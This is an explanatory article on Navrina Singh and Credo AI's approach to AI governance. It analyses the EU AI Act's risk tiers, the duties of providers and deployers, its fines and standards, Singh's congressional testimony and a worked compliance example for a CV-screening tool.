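# Navrina Singh on the EU AI Act and Compliance Readiness

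## Navrina Singh, Credo AI and how the EU AI Act works

Navrina Singh is the founder and chief executive of Credo AI, an American company that sells software and advice for governing artificial intelligence. She argues that a company needs a working system for governing its AI before any legal deadline, and that the system is worth having even where there is no deadline. Since 2022 she and Credo AI have applied that argument to the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, which came into force on 1 August 2024.

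The governance infrastructure Singh has in mind consists of an inventory of the AI a company uses, named people who answer for it, review procedures, monitoring, and stored evidence that the reviews took place. In an interview with the technology company NTT, she distinguished governance from compliance. In her account, compliance is often reactive because the company is responding to a requirement set by a government or standards body, while governance starts inside the company, with its own view of the risks it will tolerate. She drew a similar distinction at a Washington event in September 2025, arguing that stronger governance is not the same as more regulation, according to Axios' *Credo AI CEO says U.S. needs safety standards to win AI race* (2025). Governance and compliance still overlap, because she also expects governance to prepare AI systems for future rules. Her case therefore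 depends partly on how much of this system the AI Act already demands, and from whom.

### Singh's career and Credo AI's business

Singh earned a master's degree in electrical and computer engineering at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. She then worked on wireless technology at the chip company Qualcomm for more than a decade, according to *Navrina Singh wins Wisconsin Alumni Association's 2026 Luminary Award* (Kumar, 2026). At Microsoft she worked on early uses of AI in virtual agents for business customers, as Crowley wrote in *ECE alum Navrina Singh named to Time100 AI* (2025). The OECD's short profile, *Navrina Singh*, describes her roles at both companies as product and business leadership. She founded Credo AI in March 2020, according to her *Prepared Testimony of Navrina Singh* (2022) to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives.

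In April 2022 the US Department of Commerce named Singh among the first 27 members of the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the President, according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee*. It is unclear whether she is still a member. The first members were to serve for up to three years, according to Hoffman (2022) in *Commerce Department Names National AI Advisory Panel Members*, so her first term would have ended by about spring 2025. The committee's rules allow a second term, and Kumar's profile of August 2026 still lists her as a member. In July 2026 the committee's own page, NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, showed no scheduled meetings and offered the list of current members only on request. Singh formerly sat on the boards of the Mozilla Foundation and Mozilla AI, according to the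 biography published by a privacy professionals' association, IAPP's *Navrina Singh*.

Credo AI's main product is a software platform. According to the company's website, it includes a registry of a client's AI uses, models and vendors, approval workflows, risk and compliance management, and a tool for finding "shadow AI", meaning AI that staff use without their employer's knowledge. Singh told NTT that Cisco and PepsiCo use the platform as a central governance system, while less experienced companies often buy advisory services to build basic processes before they install the software. In the *Written Statement of Navrina Singh* (2023) to a US Senate forum, she named the AI Act among the rules that the platform helps clients meet. In a press release issued while the law was still pending, Credo AI launched EU AI Act Readiness, a product for tracking a company's progress towards the expected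 requirements.

Credo AI therefore earns money when companies prepare for the Act, and it gains if the Act looks hard to meet without help. Singh's other argument, that governance is worthwhile even without a deadline, also helps the company, because it gives customers a reason to buy the product if lawmakers soften the rules. She may still be right, but the law itself is a better starting point for finding out how much the Act requires.

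### How the Act sorts AI systems

The Act sorts AI systems mostly by what people use them for, and the duties grow with the risk. Article 3 defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk.

At the top, Article 5 prohibits nine practices. One is inferring people's emotions at work or in schools, so a call centre, for example, may not run software that reads its agents' moods from their voices. The Act makes an exception for medical and safety reasons. *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, an October 2024 guide from the law firm Matheson, gives the example of a system that watches a pilot for tiredness. Eight of the prohibitions have applied since February 2025. The ninth covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without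 their consent, and under the July 2026 amendments it applies from 2 December 2026.

High-risk systems, such as software that sorts CVs for a recruiter, are legal but subject to detailed duties. Under Article 6, a system is high-risk if it serves a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring or marking exams. It is also high-risk if it is part of a product that other European safety law already regulates, as with the AI safety component of a surgical robot. A provider may exempt an Annex III system by concluding that it poses no significant risk, but must document that assessment and register the system. Systems that profile individuals, which will include much recruitment software, cannot use this exemption.

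The next tier down covers systems with transparency duties under Article 50. A company that puts a customer-service chatbot on the market must design it so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. Providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text must mark the output as artificial. These duties can apply in addition to the high-risk ones, as they would for a chatbot that interviews job applicants.

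Everything else, such as Matheson's example of an email spam filter, carries few duties or none. The one general duty is AI literacy under Article 4. Since July 2026 it has required only that companies take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, not that they guarantee any individual reaches a particular level. According to the Commission, most AI systems pose limited to no risk. Because the Act requires very little for most of what a typical company runs, it is hard to argue for governance from the Act alone, and Singh has to rely on her claim that governance is worth having anyway.

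### Why general-purpose models have their own rules

Sorting by use does not work for a general-purpose AI model, which can perform many different tasks and which companies can build into many products. The same language model may be used in a spam filter, a chatbot and a CV-sorting tool, and its developer cannot know in advance how it will be used. The Act therefore places duties on the model's provider whatever the eventual use. Article 53 requires the provider to keep technical documentation, give information to the companies that build on the model, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the content used for training. The information for other companies matters most to the rest of the scheme, because the maker of a CV-sorting tool can hardly document the tool's limits if it knows nothing about the model inside. Providers can follow a voluntary code of practice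 as one way to show that they comply.

Some models are also classified as posing systemic risk, meaning risk that could affect the Union's market or society as a whole. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to pose such risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of total computation, and the Commission can designate others. Article 55 gives providers of these models four additional duties, which don't apply to companies that only buy access to them. Providers must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity.

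### Providers and deployers

A company's duties for an AI system depend on its role as well as the system's risk category. Article 3, reproduced with the latest changes in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a provider as the organisation that develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its professional work. If an American software firm sells a CV-sorting tool to a French retailer, the software firm is the provider and the retailer is the deployer. The Act applies to the American firm because Article 2 covers providers anywhere in the world that place systems on the Union market. It also covers providers and deployers outside the Union when people use the system's output inside it.

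The provider of a high-risk system carries most of the weight. Its main duties are these:

- Article 9: identify the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and repeat the exercise throughout the system's life.
- Article 10: use relevant and sufficiently representative data for training and testing, and examine the data for bias.
- Articles 11 and 18: write technical documentation before the system goes on the market, and keep it for ten years.
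- Articles 12 and 19: build in automatic logging, and keep the logs under the provider's control for at least six months.
- Article 13: give deployers instructions that explain what the system does and where it fails.
- Article 14: design the system so that people can oversee it, override it and stop it.
- Article 15: reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
- Article 17: run a documented quality management system.
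- Articles 43 and 47 to 49: assess the system's conformity with the Act, sign a declaration, apply the CE mark and, for most Annex III uses, register the system in an EU database.
- Articles 20, 72 and 73: monitor the system after sale, correct faults, and report serious incidents.

The deployer's list is shorter, and most of it stands in Article 26:

- Follow the provider's instructions, and give the task of human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it.
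- Make sure that the input data suit the purpose, as far as the deployer controls them.
- Monitor the system, tell the provider and the authorities about serious incidents, and keep logs for at least six months.
- Tell workers and their representatives before using the system at work, and tell people when it helps to make decisions about them.
- For a public authority, check that the system is in the EU database, and refrain from using it if it is not.
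- Under Article 27, assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use. This applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance.

Under Article 25, a deployer can become a provider. The French retailer would become one if it put its own name on the CV-sorting tool, substantially modified the tool, or changed the purpose of another system in a way that made it high-risk, for instance by adapting a general chatbot to rank applicants. It would then have to meet all of a provider's obligations.

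Singh's distinction between governance and compliance holds better for deployers than for providers of high-risk systems. Article 17 requires these providers to have written procedures for testing, data management, risk management and record-keeping, and a framework setting out which staff are responsible for what. This is effectively governance infrastructure, so for them governance is a legal duty. Deployers have no equivalent of Article 17, and the Act does not require them to keep an inventory of their AI. Still, a retailer that does not know which of its departments use AI cannot tell whether Article 26 applies to it, or whether one of its teams has unintentionally made it a provider. Singh's advice on this point seems sound, though it goes beyond what the Act requires.

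### Fines, standards and dates

Article 99 sets three ceilings for fines, each a fixed sum or a percentage of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ceiling is €35 million or 7% for a prohibited practice, €15 million or 3% for breaching most provider and deployer duties or the transparency duties, and €7.5 million or 1% for misleading the authorities. A company with a turnover of €2 billion faces at most €140 million for a prohibited practice and €60 million for neglecting its high-risk duties. Small and medium-sized enterprises face the lower of the two figures instead, so a firm with a turnover of €10 million risks at most €700,000 for a prohibited practice. Article 101 sets a separate ceiling for providers of general-purpose models, also €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher. Authorities may also issue warnings.

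Many of the duties behind these fines are vague. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no number or test. Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, are supposed to fill the gap. Under Article 40, a company that follows a standard cited in the Official Journal of the European Union is presumed to comply with the requirements that standard covers. Following a standard is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't must itself show that its methods satisfy the law. Using the standards can also affect who checks the system. The provider of a remote biometric identification system may assess its own product if it has applied harmonised standards in full, and otherwise needs an outside body to do so. Providers of hiring and credit-scoring systems assess themselves whether or not they apply the standards.

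The standards have come late. The preamble of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, attributes a compliance burden "heavier than expected" partly to the delay. A company that prepared early could assign responsibilities and list its systems, but without the standards it had to guess what tests its products would face.

The Act's prohibitions and literacy duty began to apply on 2 February 2025, and its rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2025, as scheduled. Most of the remaining rules, including those for Annex III high-risk uses, were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for high-risk systems in regulated products from 2 August 2027. The Digital Omnibus has since postponed both dates for high-risk systems.

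## 2022–2023: What Singh asked of lawmakers before the Act was final

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the EU's institutions reached political agreement on it in December 2023. Between those dates, Singh twice advised the US Congress on how to regulate AI. Some of her requests resemble parts of the Act, but both times she asked for American rules and did not urge Congress to copy the European ones.

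### The House testimony of September 2022

On 29 September 2022 Singh appeared before a House subcommittee on research and technology. Her prepared text does not mention the EU or its draft law, and the transcript, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Trustworthy AI* (2023), shows that she did not name Europe aloud either. Her closest remark was that a convergence on standards had begun "globally". A member asked about cooperation with the EU on standards, but he directed the question to the witness from NIST, the US standards agency. Singh was more explicit in a later interview, Nextgov's *Expert Analysis of Dangerous Artificial Intelligences in Government*, where she said that the principles of the AI Bill of Rights, a White House blueprint, aligned with emerging rules in the United States, the EU and Canada. She offered no opinion on the European draft.

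Singh told the subcommittee that companies should assess an AI system throughout its life, from design and testing to everyday use, because a single assessment cannot establish that a system is responsible. The Act has very similar requirements to repeat the risk assessment and monitor a system after sale, but they apply only to high-risk systems. Singh did not limit her recommendation to those systems.

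She also wanted Congress to make companies report on how they buy, build and use AI. She said many were reluctant to publish test results because, without common standards, they could not tell whether their figures were good or bad compared with a competitor's. If everyone had to report, policymakers could compare the results, arrive at benchmarks and eventually set standards they could enforce. The Act takes almost the opposite approach, setting legal requirements first and leaving standards bodies to fill in the detail. Most of the documentation it requires goes to specific recipients, such as the authorities or the deployer, and it imposes no general duty to publish test results in a form that allows comparison across an industry.

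Singh thought the standards should be "globally interoperable" and should allow for small firms having less capacity than multinationals. The Act offers less interoperability than she asked for, because an international standard brings a presumption of compliance only if the EU adopts it as a harmonised standard.

Singh asked for more law than the US Chamber of Commerce did. Its witness, Jordan Crenshaw, called prescriptive regulation premature and preferred voluntary frameworks. In her written testimony, Singh called the idea that regulation would drive US companies offshore or make AI stagnate "a false premise". As evidence, she cited Credo AI's clients, who repeatedly said they wanted their systems to be compliant, safe and fair. But customers of a governance company are hardly a typical sample, and a company can want guidance without being willing to accept every burden that comes with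 it.

The dispute has continued since the Act came into force. In *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, written for a Washington think tank, Nagrath (2026) argued that compliance costs and possible fines could discourage American companies from investing in AI and so weaken the country's lead over China. Her claim and Singh's can both be true, because Nagrath was concerned with how European law affects investment, while Singh was talking about American law and relocation. Moving abroad would not free a company from the AI Act, which applies wherever the provider is based.

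### Why a loan model and a cancer detector need different tests

Singh also asked for rules suited to each use of AI, and she defended this request with an example about fairness. She explained that data scientists have two main ways to check a system for bias. They can test for parity of outcomes, which means the system confers a benefit on different groups at the same rate, or parity of performance, which means it is equally accurate for each group.

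Singh chose parity of outcomes as the fairness test for a model that predicts who should get a loan. She would call the model unfair if it found white men creditworthy much more often than Black women. The same test would make no sense for a system that looks for tumours in a scan, because some cancers are more common in one group than another. The important test for that system is whether it works equally well for everyone.

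The two tests can give very different results. Suppose a breast cancer detector examines 10,000 women and 10,000 men, and 100 of the women and one of the men have the disease. A perfect detector would flag 100 women and one man, so it would have parity of performance but not parity of outcomes. If its designers forced it to flag 50 people in each group, it would miss at least 50 women with cancer and wrongly flag at least 49 healthy men.

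Even after choosing parity of performance, a designer has to decide which errors matter most. In Singh's example of a cancer detector, false negative rates should be similar across groups, so that it misses about the same share of cancer patients in each, because a missed tumour can kill. For a phone that unlocks by recognising a face, she thought the false positive rate might matter more, because a false positive could let a stranger in.

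The example shows that no single measure fits every use, but not which measure is right for a given use, and Singh's choice for loans is debatable. If two groups in a lender's records repaid at different rates, a model that predicted repayment perfectly would approve them at different rates too, so the lender would have to give up some accuracy to equalise approvals. She defined a fair system as one that does not perpetuate or amplify harmful social biases, which explains her preference, but a lender could reasonably reply that equal error rates are fairer to individual applicants.

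Jake LaTurner, a member of the subcommittee, asked how Congress could write meaningful regulation without a common measure. Singh pointed to NIST's work with industry, standards for particular contexts and transparency reporting. She also wrote in her testimony that the company building a system should have a say in what counts as acceptable performance. That is sensible as far as technical knowledge goes, but it could let the company choose the measure on which it looks best. Public reporting would offer some protection if the company had to explain its choice.

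Under the Act, a system's use matters mainly in determining its risk category. High-risk systems face largely the same requirements, and the Act specifies no fairness measure for either a credit-scoring model or a cancer detector that counts as a regulated medical device. It therefore avoids the single definition Singh warned against, but it also lacks the specific tests she wanted instead.

### The Senate statement of November 2023

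Singh wrote to the Senate on 29 November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release. Much of the debate had by then moved to foundation models, roughly what the Act calls general-purpose AI models. Her statement was for one of the AI Insight Forums, a series of meetings at which, according to Credo AI's *Our Ethos*, experts debated approaches to regulation in the hope of reaching a consensus. This time she mentioned the European law, though she did not assess its contents. Her conclusion cites the "expected EU AI Act", a White House executive order, a G7 code of conduct and the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety as evidence that governments were starting to act.

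Singh now proposed disclosure across the whole supply chain, from foundation models such as GPT-4 and the infrastructure beneath them to the finished application. She imagined a "report card" for every AI system, covering its performance, robustness, fairness and risks. Companies would assess a system's likely impact before deploying it and disclose what percentage of their investment went into AI safety and governance. She offered Credo AI's own AI Trust Reports as one way of doing this, so she was partly asking for something her company already sold.

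The Act's information duties follow a similar chain, from the model's provider to the companies that build on it and then to deployers. But the Act requires only some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights assessment, and it doesn't require anyone to publish a spending percentage. The spending percentage seems the weakest of her proposals, because a company could raise its figure by relabelling ordinary engineering as safety work, and a high figure would not show that its systems were safe.

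Singh also asked for "AI assurance sandboxes", controlled settings where companies could test their methods for transparency and for reducing risk. Regulators would give them feedback, and the companies would have a "grace period" with no financial penalties for early mistakes. The Act also provides for regulatory sandboxes, which the Commission had included in its 2021 proposal. Under Article 57, a company that keeps to the agreed plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith does not face administrative fines for infringing the Act, though it remains liable for damage to third parties. This protection covers only work inside the sandbox, so companies that are still preparing get no general grace period.

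Her last request was for an independent federal agency or a Cabinet-level post to regulate AI, including foundation models, oversee investment in research and coordinate a national strategy. She wrote that existing agencies should also gain AI expertise, but might be unable to provide the proactive guardrails that generative AI needed. The EU divides oversight in a comparable way. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) describes national authorities supervising most AI systems, with coordination at EU level. The AI Office oversees general-purpose models, but it is part of the Commission rather than an independent agency of the kind Singh proposed.

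### A product for an unfinished law

While Singh was asking Congress for rules, Credo AI was already selling help with preparing for the EU AI Act. In October 2023, while the Act was still being negotiated, the company launched its EU AI Act Readiness Pack. This was a Policy Pack, Credo AI's name for a set of requirements from a law or standard that its software applies to a particular use of AI.

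According to Credo AI, a customer first entered each of its uses of AI in a register, which showed the likely risk category under the draft. The software then listed the requirements for that use and gave it a "readiness score" with the gaps still to close. The requirements came from what Credo AI called the "core, generally applicable elements" of the draft, such as a risk management system, technical documentation and human oversight, all of which remained in the adopted Act. The scores were less reliable, because negotiators could still change which uses counted as high-risk, and no harmonised standards existed for judging whether a company's documentation or testing was good enough.

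In the launch announcement, Singh said Credo AI had learned from enterprises that adding an AI governance layer was "non-negotiable". She was describing what she believed businesses needed as AI spread through their work. The remark is not evidence of a legal duty, because the law was not yet final.

The announcement on Credo AI's website also warned of fines of up to €40 million or 7% of global annual revenue, and said that the figures were still under negotiation. The adopted maximum is €35 million or 7%. The maximum fine is the same under both versions for companies with revenue above about €571 million, because 7% of their revenue exceeds €40 million.

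More seriously, the Readiness Pack dealt mainly with high-risk duties, to which the maximum fine does not apply. The ceiling for those duties is €15 million or 3% of turnover, so a company with a turnover of €1 billion that neglected them would risk a fine of up to €30 million, rather than the €70 million suggested by the headline figure. Credo AI added that the fine was nearly twice the maximum under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. For high-risk duties, the ceiling is now lower than the GDPR's maximum of €20 million or 4%.

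### Does preparing for Europe prepare a company for other countries?

Credo AI claimed that companies could also use the Readiness Pack to begin preparing for future AI rules around the world. That March, Singh (2023) had similarly written in *Credo AI expands its global footprint and grows its team in Europe* that the Act was expected to have a worldwide "Brussels Effect" like the GDPR's.

*Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) distinguishes two senses of the term. The effect is de jure when governments model their own laws on an EU law, and de facto when companies apply EU rules to their products everywhere because a single version is cheaper than several. Credo AI's claim depends mostly on the de jure effect, since a company needs to prepare for other countries' rules only if those countries adopt some.

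In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) judged both to be likely for parts of the EU's planned AI regulation. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* predicted only a limited Brussels effect.

So far few governments have copied the Act. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, an article from the Washington policy institute CEPA, found that Peru had passed laws echoing it and that Norway, which is outside the EU but closely tied to its market, was incorporating the Act itself. Canada and Brazil had drafted similar bills but had not passed them when the article appeared. Britain, Japan, Singapore and several others preferred lighter or voluntary approaches.

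South Korea's AI Basic Act is a useful test of Credo AI's claim. It borrows the European vocabulary of risk and transparency, but according to CEPA, the developer of a "high-impact" system only has to file a risk review with a ministry, and outside certification is optional. Fines are capped at 30 million won, or about €21,000. A company that had prepared for the EU would already have the inventory and most of the analysis needed for the Korean review. It would still have to learn which systems Korea regulates and what the ministry requires, and much of its European paperwork would be of no use there.

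The claim is therefore true of general processes but much less true of legal compliance. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026) found that the jurisdictions it studied share broad aims, such as preventing harm and promoting innovation, but prioritize them differently. A risk register will be useful under most such laws, but an EU declaration of conformity will not.

There are several explanations for why the Act has had less influence abroad than the GDPR. Mok (2025), in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, points out that many countries now want their own models and AI companies, and that the United States and China treat AI as industrial policy. Crum argues that privacy law dealt with fairly well-defined harms, whereas governments do not yet know which AI rules will work. He therefore expects them to borrow selectively from one another, with the EU learning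 as well as teaching. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) cites critics who warn that European rules may not suit poorer countries' economies or enforcement capacity.

### Companies that follow the Act outside Europe

Companies could still spread European rules even if no other government copied them. In a Thomson Reuters Foundation study of 2,973 companies, 47% of those that cite the Act in their disclosures have their headquarters outside the EU, and American companies are the largest national group among them (Hajdari, 2026, *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*).

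The percentage represents a small number of companies. Only 13% of the sample had any formal AI governance framework, and 53% of those cited the Act, so about 96 non-EU companies, or roughly 3% of the sample, cited it. The study described the effect as visible but "not yet broad-based".

A foreign headquarters also does not show that a company follows the Act by choice. Hajdari wrote that these companies have no legal obligation to do so, but many may well have one. National Law Review's *Extraterritorial Scope of the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the Act can bind firms with no physical presence in Europe. Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, accordingly treats extraterritorial reach as a distinct kind of Brussels effect. An American firm that cites the Act because it sells to French customers is obeying the law. If the same firm gave customers in Ohio the same protections, that would be evidence of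 the de facto Brussels effect.

It is uncertain whether companies will do that. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, argues that separate governance systems for different markets may be too complex and risky. It also acknowledges that some American firms responded to earlier EU digital rules by changing only their European services. Citing the Act is also weak evidence that a company follows it. Thomson Reuters reported that 72% of companies in the same data conducted no AI impact assessments.

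## 2024–2025: Turning the adopted Act into company procedures

On 13 March 2024 the European Parliament approved the AI Act, and in the same week Credo AI announced new governance software. In the press release (Credo AI, 2024), Singh called the Act one of the most comprehensive sets of AI regulations to date. She stressed that it would bind "any company that is doing business in the EU", not just European companies. She argued that companies that invested in governance now would be better placed in the global AI market.

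Singh's description of who must comply is a useful warning to American companies, but it isn't exact. A shoe company that sells in Europe but uses no AI has no duties under the Act, while a company with no European customers can have duties if people in the Union use the output of its AI. The release contained no evidence that early investment gives companies a commercial advantage.

Credo AI based the software's workflows on Article 9 (risk management) and Article 17 (quality management). Both articles apply only to providers of high-risk systems. A company that buys its AI from vendors is usually a deployer and needs a different list of tasks, which Credo AI supplied in later guidance.

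### Credo AI's method, applied to a hiring tool

Under Credo AI's method, a company registers each use of AI, answers a questionnaire about it, determines its role and the risk category, applies a matching Policy Pack, collects evidence and keeps monitoring. For example, an American company that buys a CV-screening tool and uses it to shortlist applicants for jobs in Germany would start by registering that use. The steps come from Credo AI's guides and product pages rather than from Singh's own statements, and they apply the approach of the 2023 Readiness Pack to the final law.

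The company would first enter the tool in a register. Credo AI recommended tracking both bought and internally developed AI this way in its guide to preparing for the Act. Each entry describes a use rather than a product. If the same software also drafted job adverts, that would be a separate entry, because ranking applicants is a high-risk use and drafting an advert probably isn't. Credo AI also listed registering "all use cases" in the EU database as a possible duty, which is too broad. Providers register most Annex III systems there, but a private employer that only uses one does not have to.

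The questionnaire is the next step, and Credo AI explained in guidance from about January 2025 that the answers show whether a use is prohibited, what role the company has and whether the system is high-risk. The CV tool is legal but high-risk, although a feature that read applicants' emotions from video interviews could make it prohibited.

The American company is a deployer because it uses another firm's tool. Under Article 2, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026), its duties depend on whether the tool's output "is used in the Union". If all the recruiters work in Chicago, the company could argue that they use the output there, but relying on that argument would be risky when the jobs are in Germany.

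The CV tool is easy to classify, but a questionnaire cannot settle doubtful cases. The law firm Lewis Silkin reported that the Commission published its detailed draft guidelines on high-risk classification only in 2026, so in 2025 Credo AI and its customers had to interpret many of the categories themselves.

Credo AI offered five Policy Packs for the Act, covering high-risk providers, high-risk deployers, technical documentation, transparency duties and general-purpose models. The CV tool calls for the deployer pack. Credo AI describes its packs as "checklists of actionable steps", and the company using the tool would need evidence for each item. The Act does not prescribe a format for this evidence, but a sensible file might contain:

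- the names of recruiters who can overrule the tool's ranking, with records of their training;
- a dated notice to workers' representatives and affected staff, sent before first use;
- the text that tells applicants a high-risk AI system is helping to assess them;
- the part of the vendor's contract that settles who keeps the logs, since the company must keep only those under its control;
- the data protection impact assessment, if privacy law requires one, drawing on the vendor's instructions.

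An ordinary private employer would need evidence of AI literacy measures to complete Credo AI's pack. It would not have to carry out the separate fundamental rights assessment under Article 27. For a hiring tool, the duties specific to high-risk deployers now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 26*.

Monitoring starts once recruiters use the tool. They might notice that it keeps rejecting qualified applicants over 50, a problem the company could easily miss if it checked the tool only at purchase. Under the official text in the European Commission's *Article 26*, if the company has reason to think that the tool presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the tool and inform both the vendor and the authorities.

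### When the deployer becomes the provider

If the company puts its own name on the tool, it becomes the provider under the European Commission's *Article 25*, even if it has not changed the code. The company and the vendor may allocate the obligations differently by contract, so a company that wants its own logo on the applicant portal should agree on the allocation with the vendor first.

A substantial modification has the same effect. Article 3 defines this as a change that the original provider did not foresee in its conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Retraining the tool on the company's own past hiring decisions would probably qualify, because it could introduce biases the vendor never tested for. Adjusting a setting that the vendor has assessed and described in its instructions probably would not. The boundary remains uncertain.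 In June 2026 the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

The company would then take on all the provider's duties, from examining the training data for bias to assessing the tool's conformity. It would generally have to report a serious incident within 15 days. It would also keep its duties as a deployer, because its recruiters would still be using the tool.

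The company could hardly do this without the vendor's help. The vendor stops being the provider of that system but must cooperate with the new provider. Since July 2026, the Act has specified that this cooperation includes, where relevant, handing over sufficient technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing.

A vendor is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. The seller of a general chatbot can use this exemption, but the seller of a CV-screening tool hardly can, because the tool is already high-risk. A company that adapted such a chatbot to rank applicants could therefore take on all of a provider's duties with no right to the documents it needs to fulfil them.

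Under Credo AI's method, a company planning a change like this should answer the questionnaire again. The software announced in March 2024 included a feature for automating such workflows, but someone still has to report the change. Otherwise the register will keep listing the company as a deployer.

### Does the Act create a need for specialised software?

Credo AI bases its case for governance infrastructure on the premise that a company's duties under the Act depend on its role and on how the AI system is used. The hiring example supports this. But most AI systems carry few duties or none, so the premise justifies a brief check of every system and full documentation for only some.

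The duties also continue after launch, when providers must monitor their systems and deployers must watch for risks. CERRE points out that AI systems change frequently. Together, these are a strong reason to repeat reviews, at least for high-risk systems.

It is less clear how much proof a company needs. According to the text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, Article 16 requires a provider of a high-risk system to demonstrate the system's conformity when an authority makes a reasoned request. Deployers must keep logs and cooperate with authorities, but the Act does not require them to store evidence for every duty. Storing it is still prudent, because a deployer under investigation would otherwise have to rely on its employees' memories.

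The remaining premise, that large companies run many AI systems, is plausible, but the number of systems alone does not show how much work the Act creates. Suppose a company has 200 uses of AI, of which ten are high-risk with 15 requirements each. One careful employee could track those 150 requirements in a spreadsheet. A bank with 300 high-risk uses would have 4,500 requirements spread across many teams and countries, and software that assigned tasks and flagged missing evidence could save it a lot of work.

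The four premises therefore show that many companies need an organised process. Whether they also need specialised software depends on their size, how many high-risk systems they have, and whether their existing compliance software is adequate. No product can determine whether a modification is substantial or give a recruiter the authority to overrule a ranking.

Independent research supports Credo AI's view that companies find the Act difficult. *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) draws on 15 semi-structured interviews from September and October 2025 and a workshop with 15 stakeholders. The participants came from companies of various sizes and from civil society. Companies generally supported the Act's risk-based approach but struggled with high-risk classification, documentation and the division of responsibilities between suppliers and users. Credo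 AI's questionnaire and Policy Packs address these problems.

The researchers chose participants for their range of perspectives, so the study can show which problems occur but not how common they are or the average cost of compliance. The German AI Association, an industry group, supported the study. Not all of the findings support buying a new platform. Some participants were preparing by building their own expertise and fitting the Act into existing processes, and many of their complaints were about vague definitions and overlapping laws, which software cannot fix.

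A survey by the consultancy McKinsey suggests that many companies lacked a mature process to begin with. *The European Union AI Act* (2024) reports that 71% of the 180 organisations surveyed in early 2024, from five sectors in the EU, rated their AI risk governance as less than mature. The companies assessed themselves, and McKinsey, like Credo AI, sells advice to companies that want to improve.

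Participants in the study by Hacker and colleagues thought the Act burdened smaller companies disproportionately. A start-up with one hiring product has to meet a provider's duties with few staff, but it does not have hundreds of systems to track, so the argument from scale does not apply to it. It may need legal and technical expertise much more than a central register.

The EU's July 2026 amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), let small and medium-sized companies, and those slightly larger, use a simplified form for technical documentation. Quality management must be proportionate to the provider's size, but the AI system must be just as safe. These changes weaken the case for a small provider to buy an elaborate platform.

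### What companies need from the makers of general-purpose models

Many companies use AI built on a general-purpose model from a developer such as OpenAI or Google. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires the developer to give the authorities, on request, technical documentation covering the model's training, testing and evaluation results. The developer must give separate information to companies that build the model into their own AI systems, explaining its capabilities and limitations well enough for them to meet their own obligations.

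A company that only gives its staff a finished chatbot has no such right under Article 53, because it is not building a system. It has to rely on its contract and any instructions that come with the product. At a minimum, it should ask which uses the supplier permits, where the model tends to fail, what happens to the data staff enter, and whether the supplier will announce changes to the model. If the company builds its own CV-ranking tool on the model, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system and can ask for the Article 53 information.

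The company may not get much information from the provider if the model is open source. Providers of open models are exempt from both documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. The company would then have to rely on published information and its own tests.

Fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on new data, rarely makes a company the model's provider. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) describes a threshold of one third of the computation used to train the original model. For a model trained with 3 × 10^24 operations, the threshold would be 10^24 operations, far more than a company would need to fine-tune it on a few thousand CVs. The same fine-tuning could still be a substantial modification of a hiring tool that contains the model, so a company has to check both rules.

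The Commission published the voluntary code of practice for model providers on 10 July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters cover the Article 53 duties, and the transparency chapter includes a standard form for documenting a model. The safety and security chapter is only for providers of models with systemic risk.

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 signatories of the full code, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft. Meta is not on the list, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A company choosing a model can take a signature as evidence that the provider's documentation will follow a familiar format. Providers that did not sign have the same legal duties but must prove compliance in another way.

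### Credo AI's part in the EU's voluntary schemes

Credo AI's own *Building Trust by Design* (Rovilos, 2025) describes the company as an "active contributor" to this code but does not identify any provision that Credo AI influenced. Taking part was not rare. The European Office of Cyprus' *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* reports that thirteen independent experts developed the code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders.

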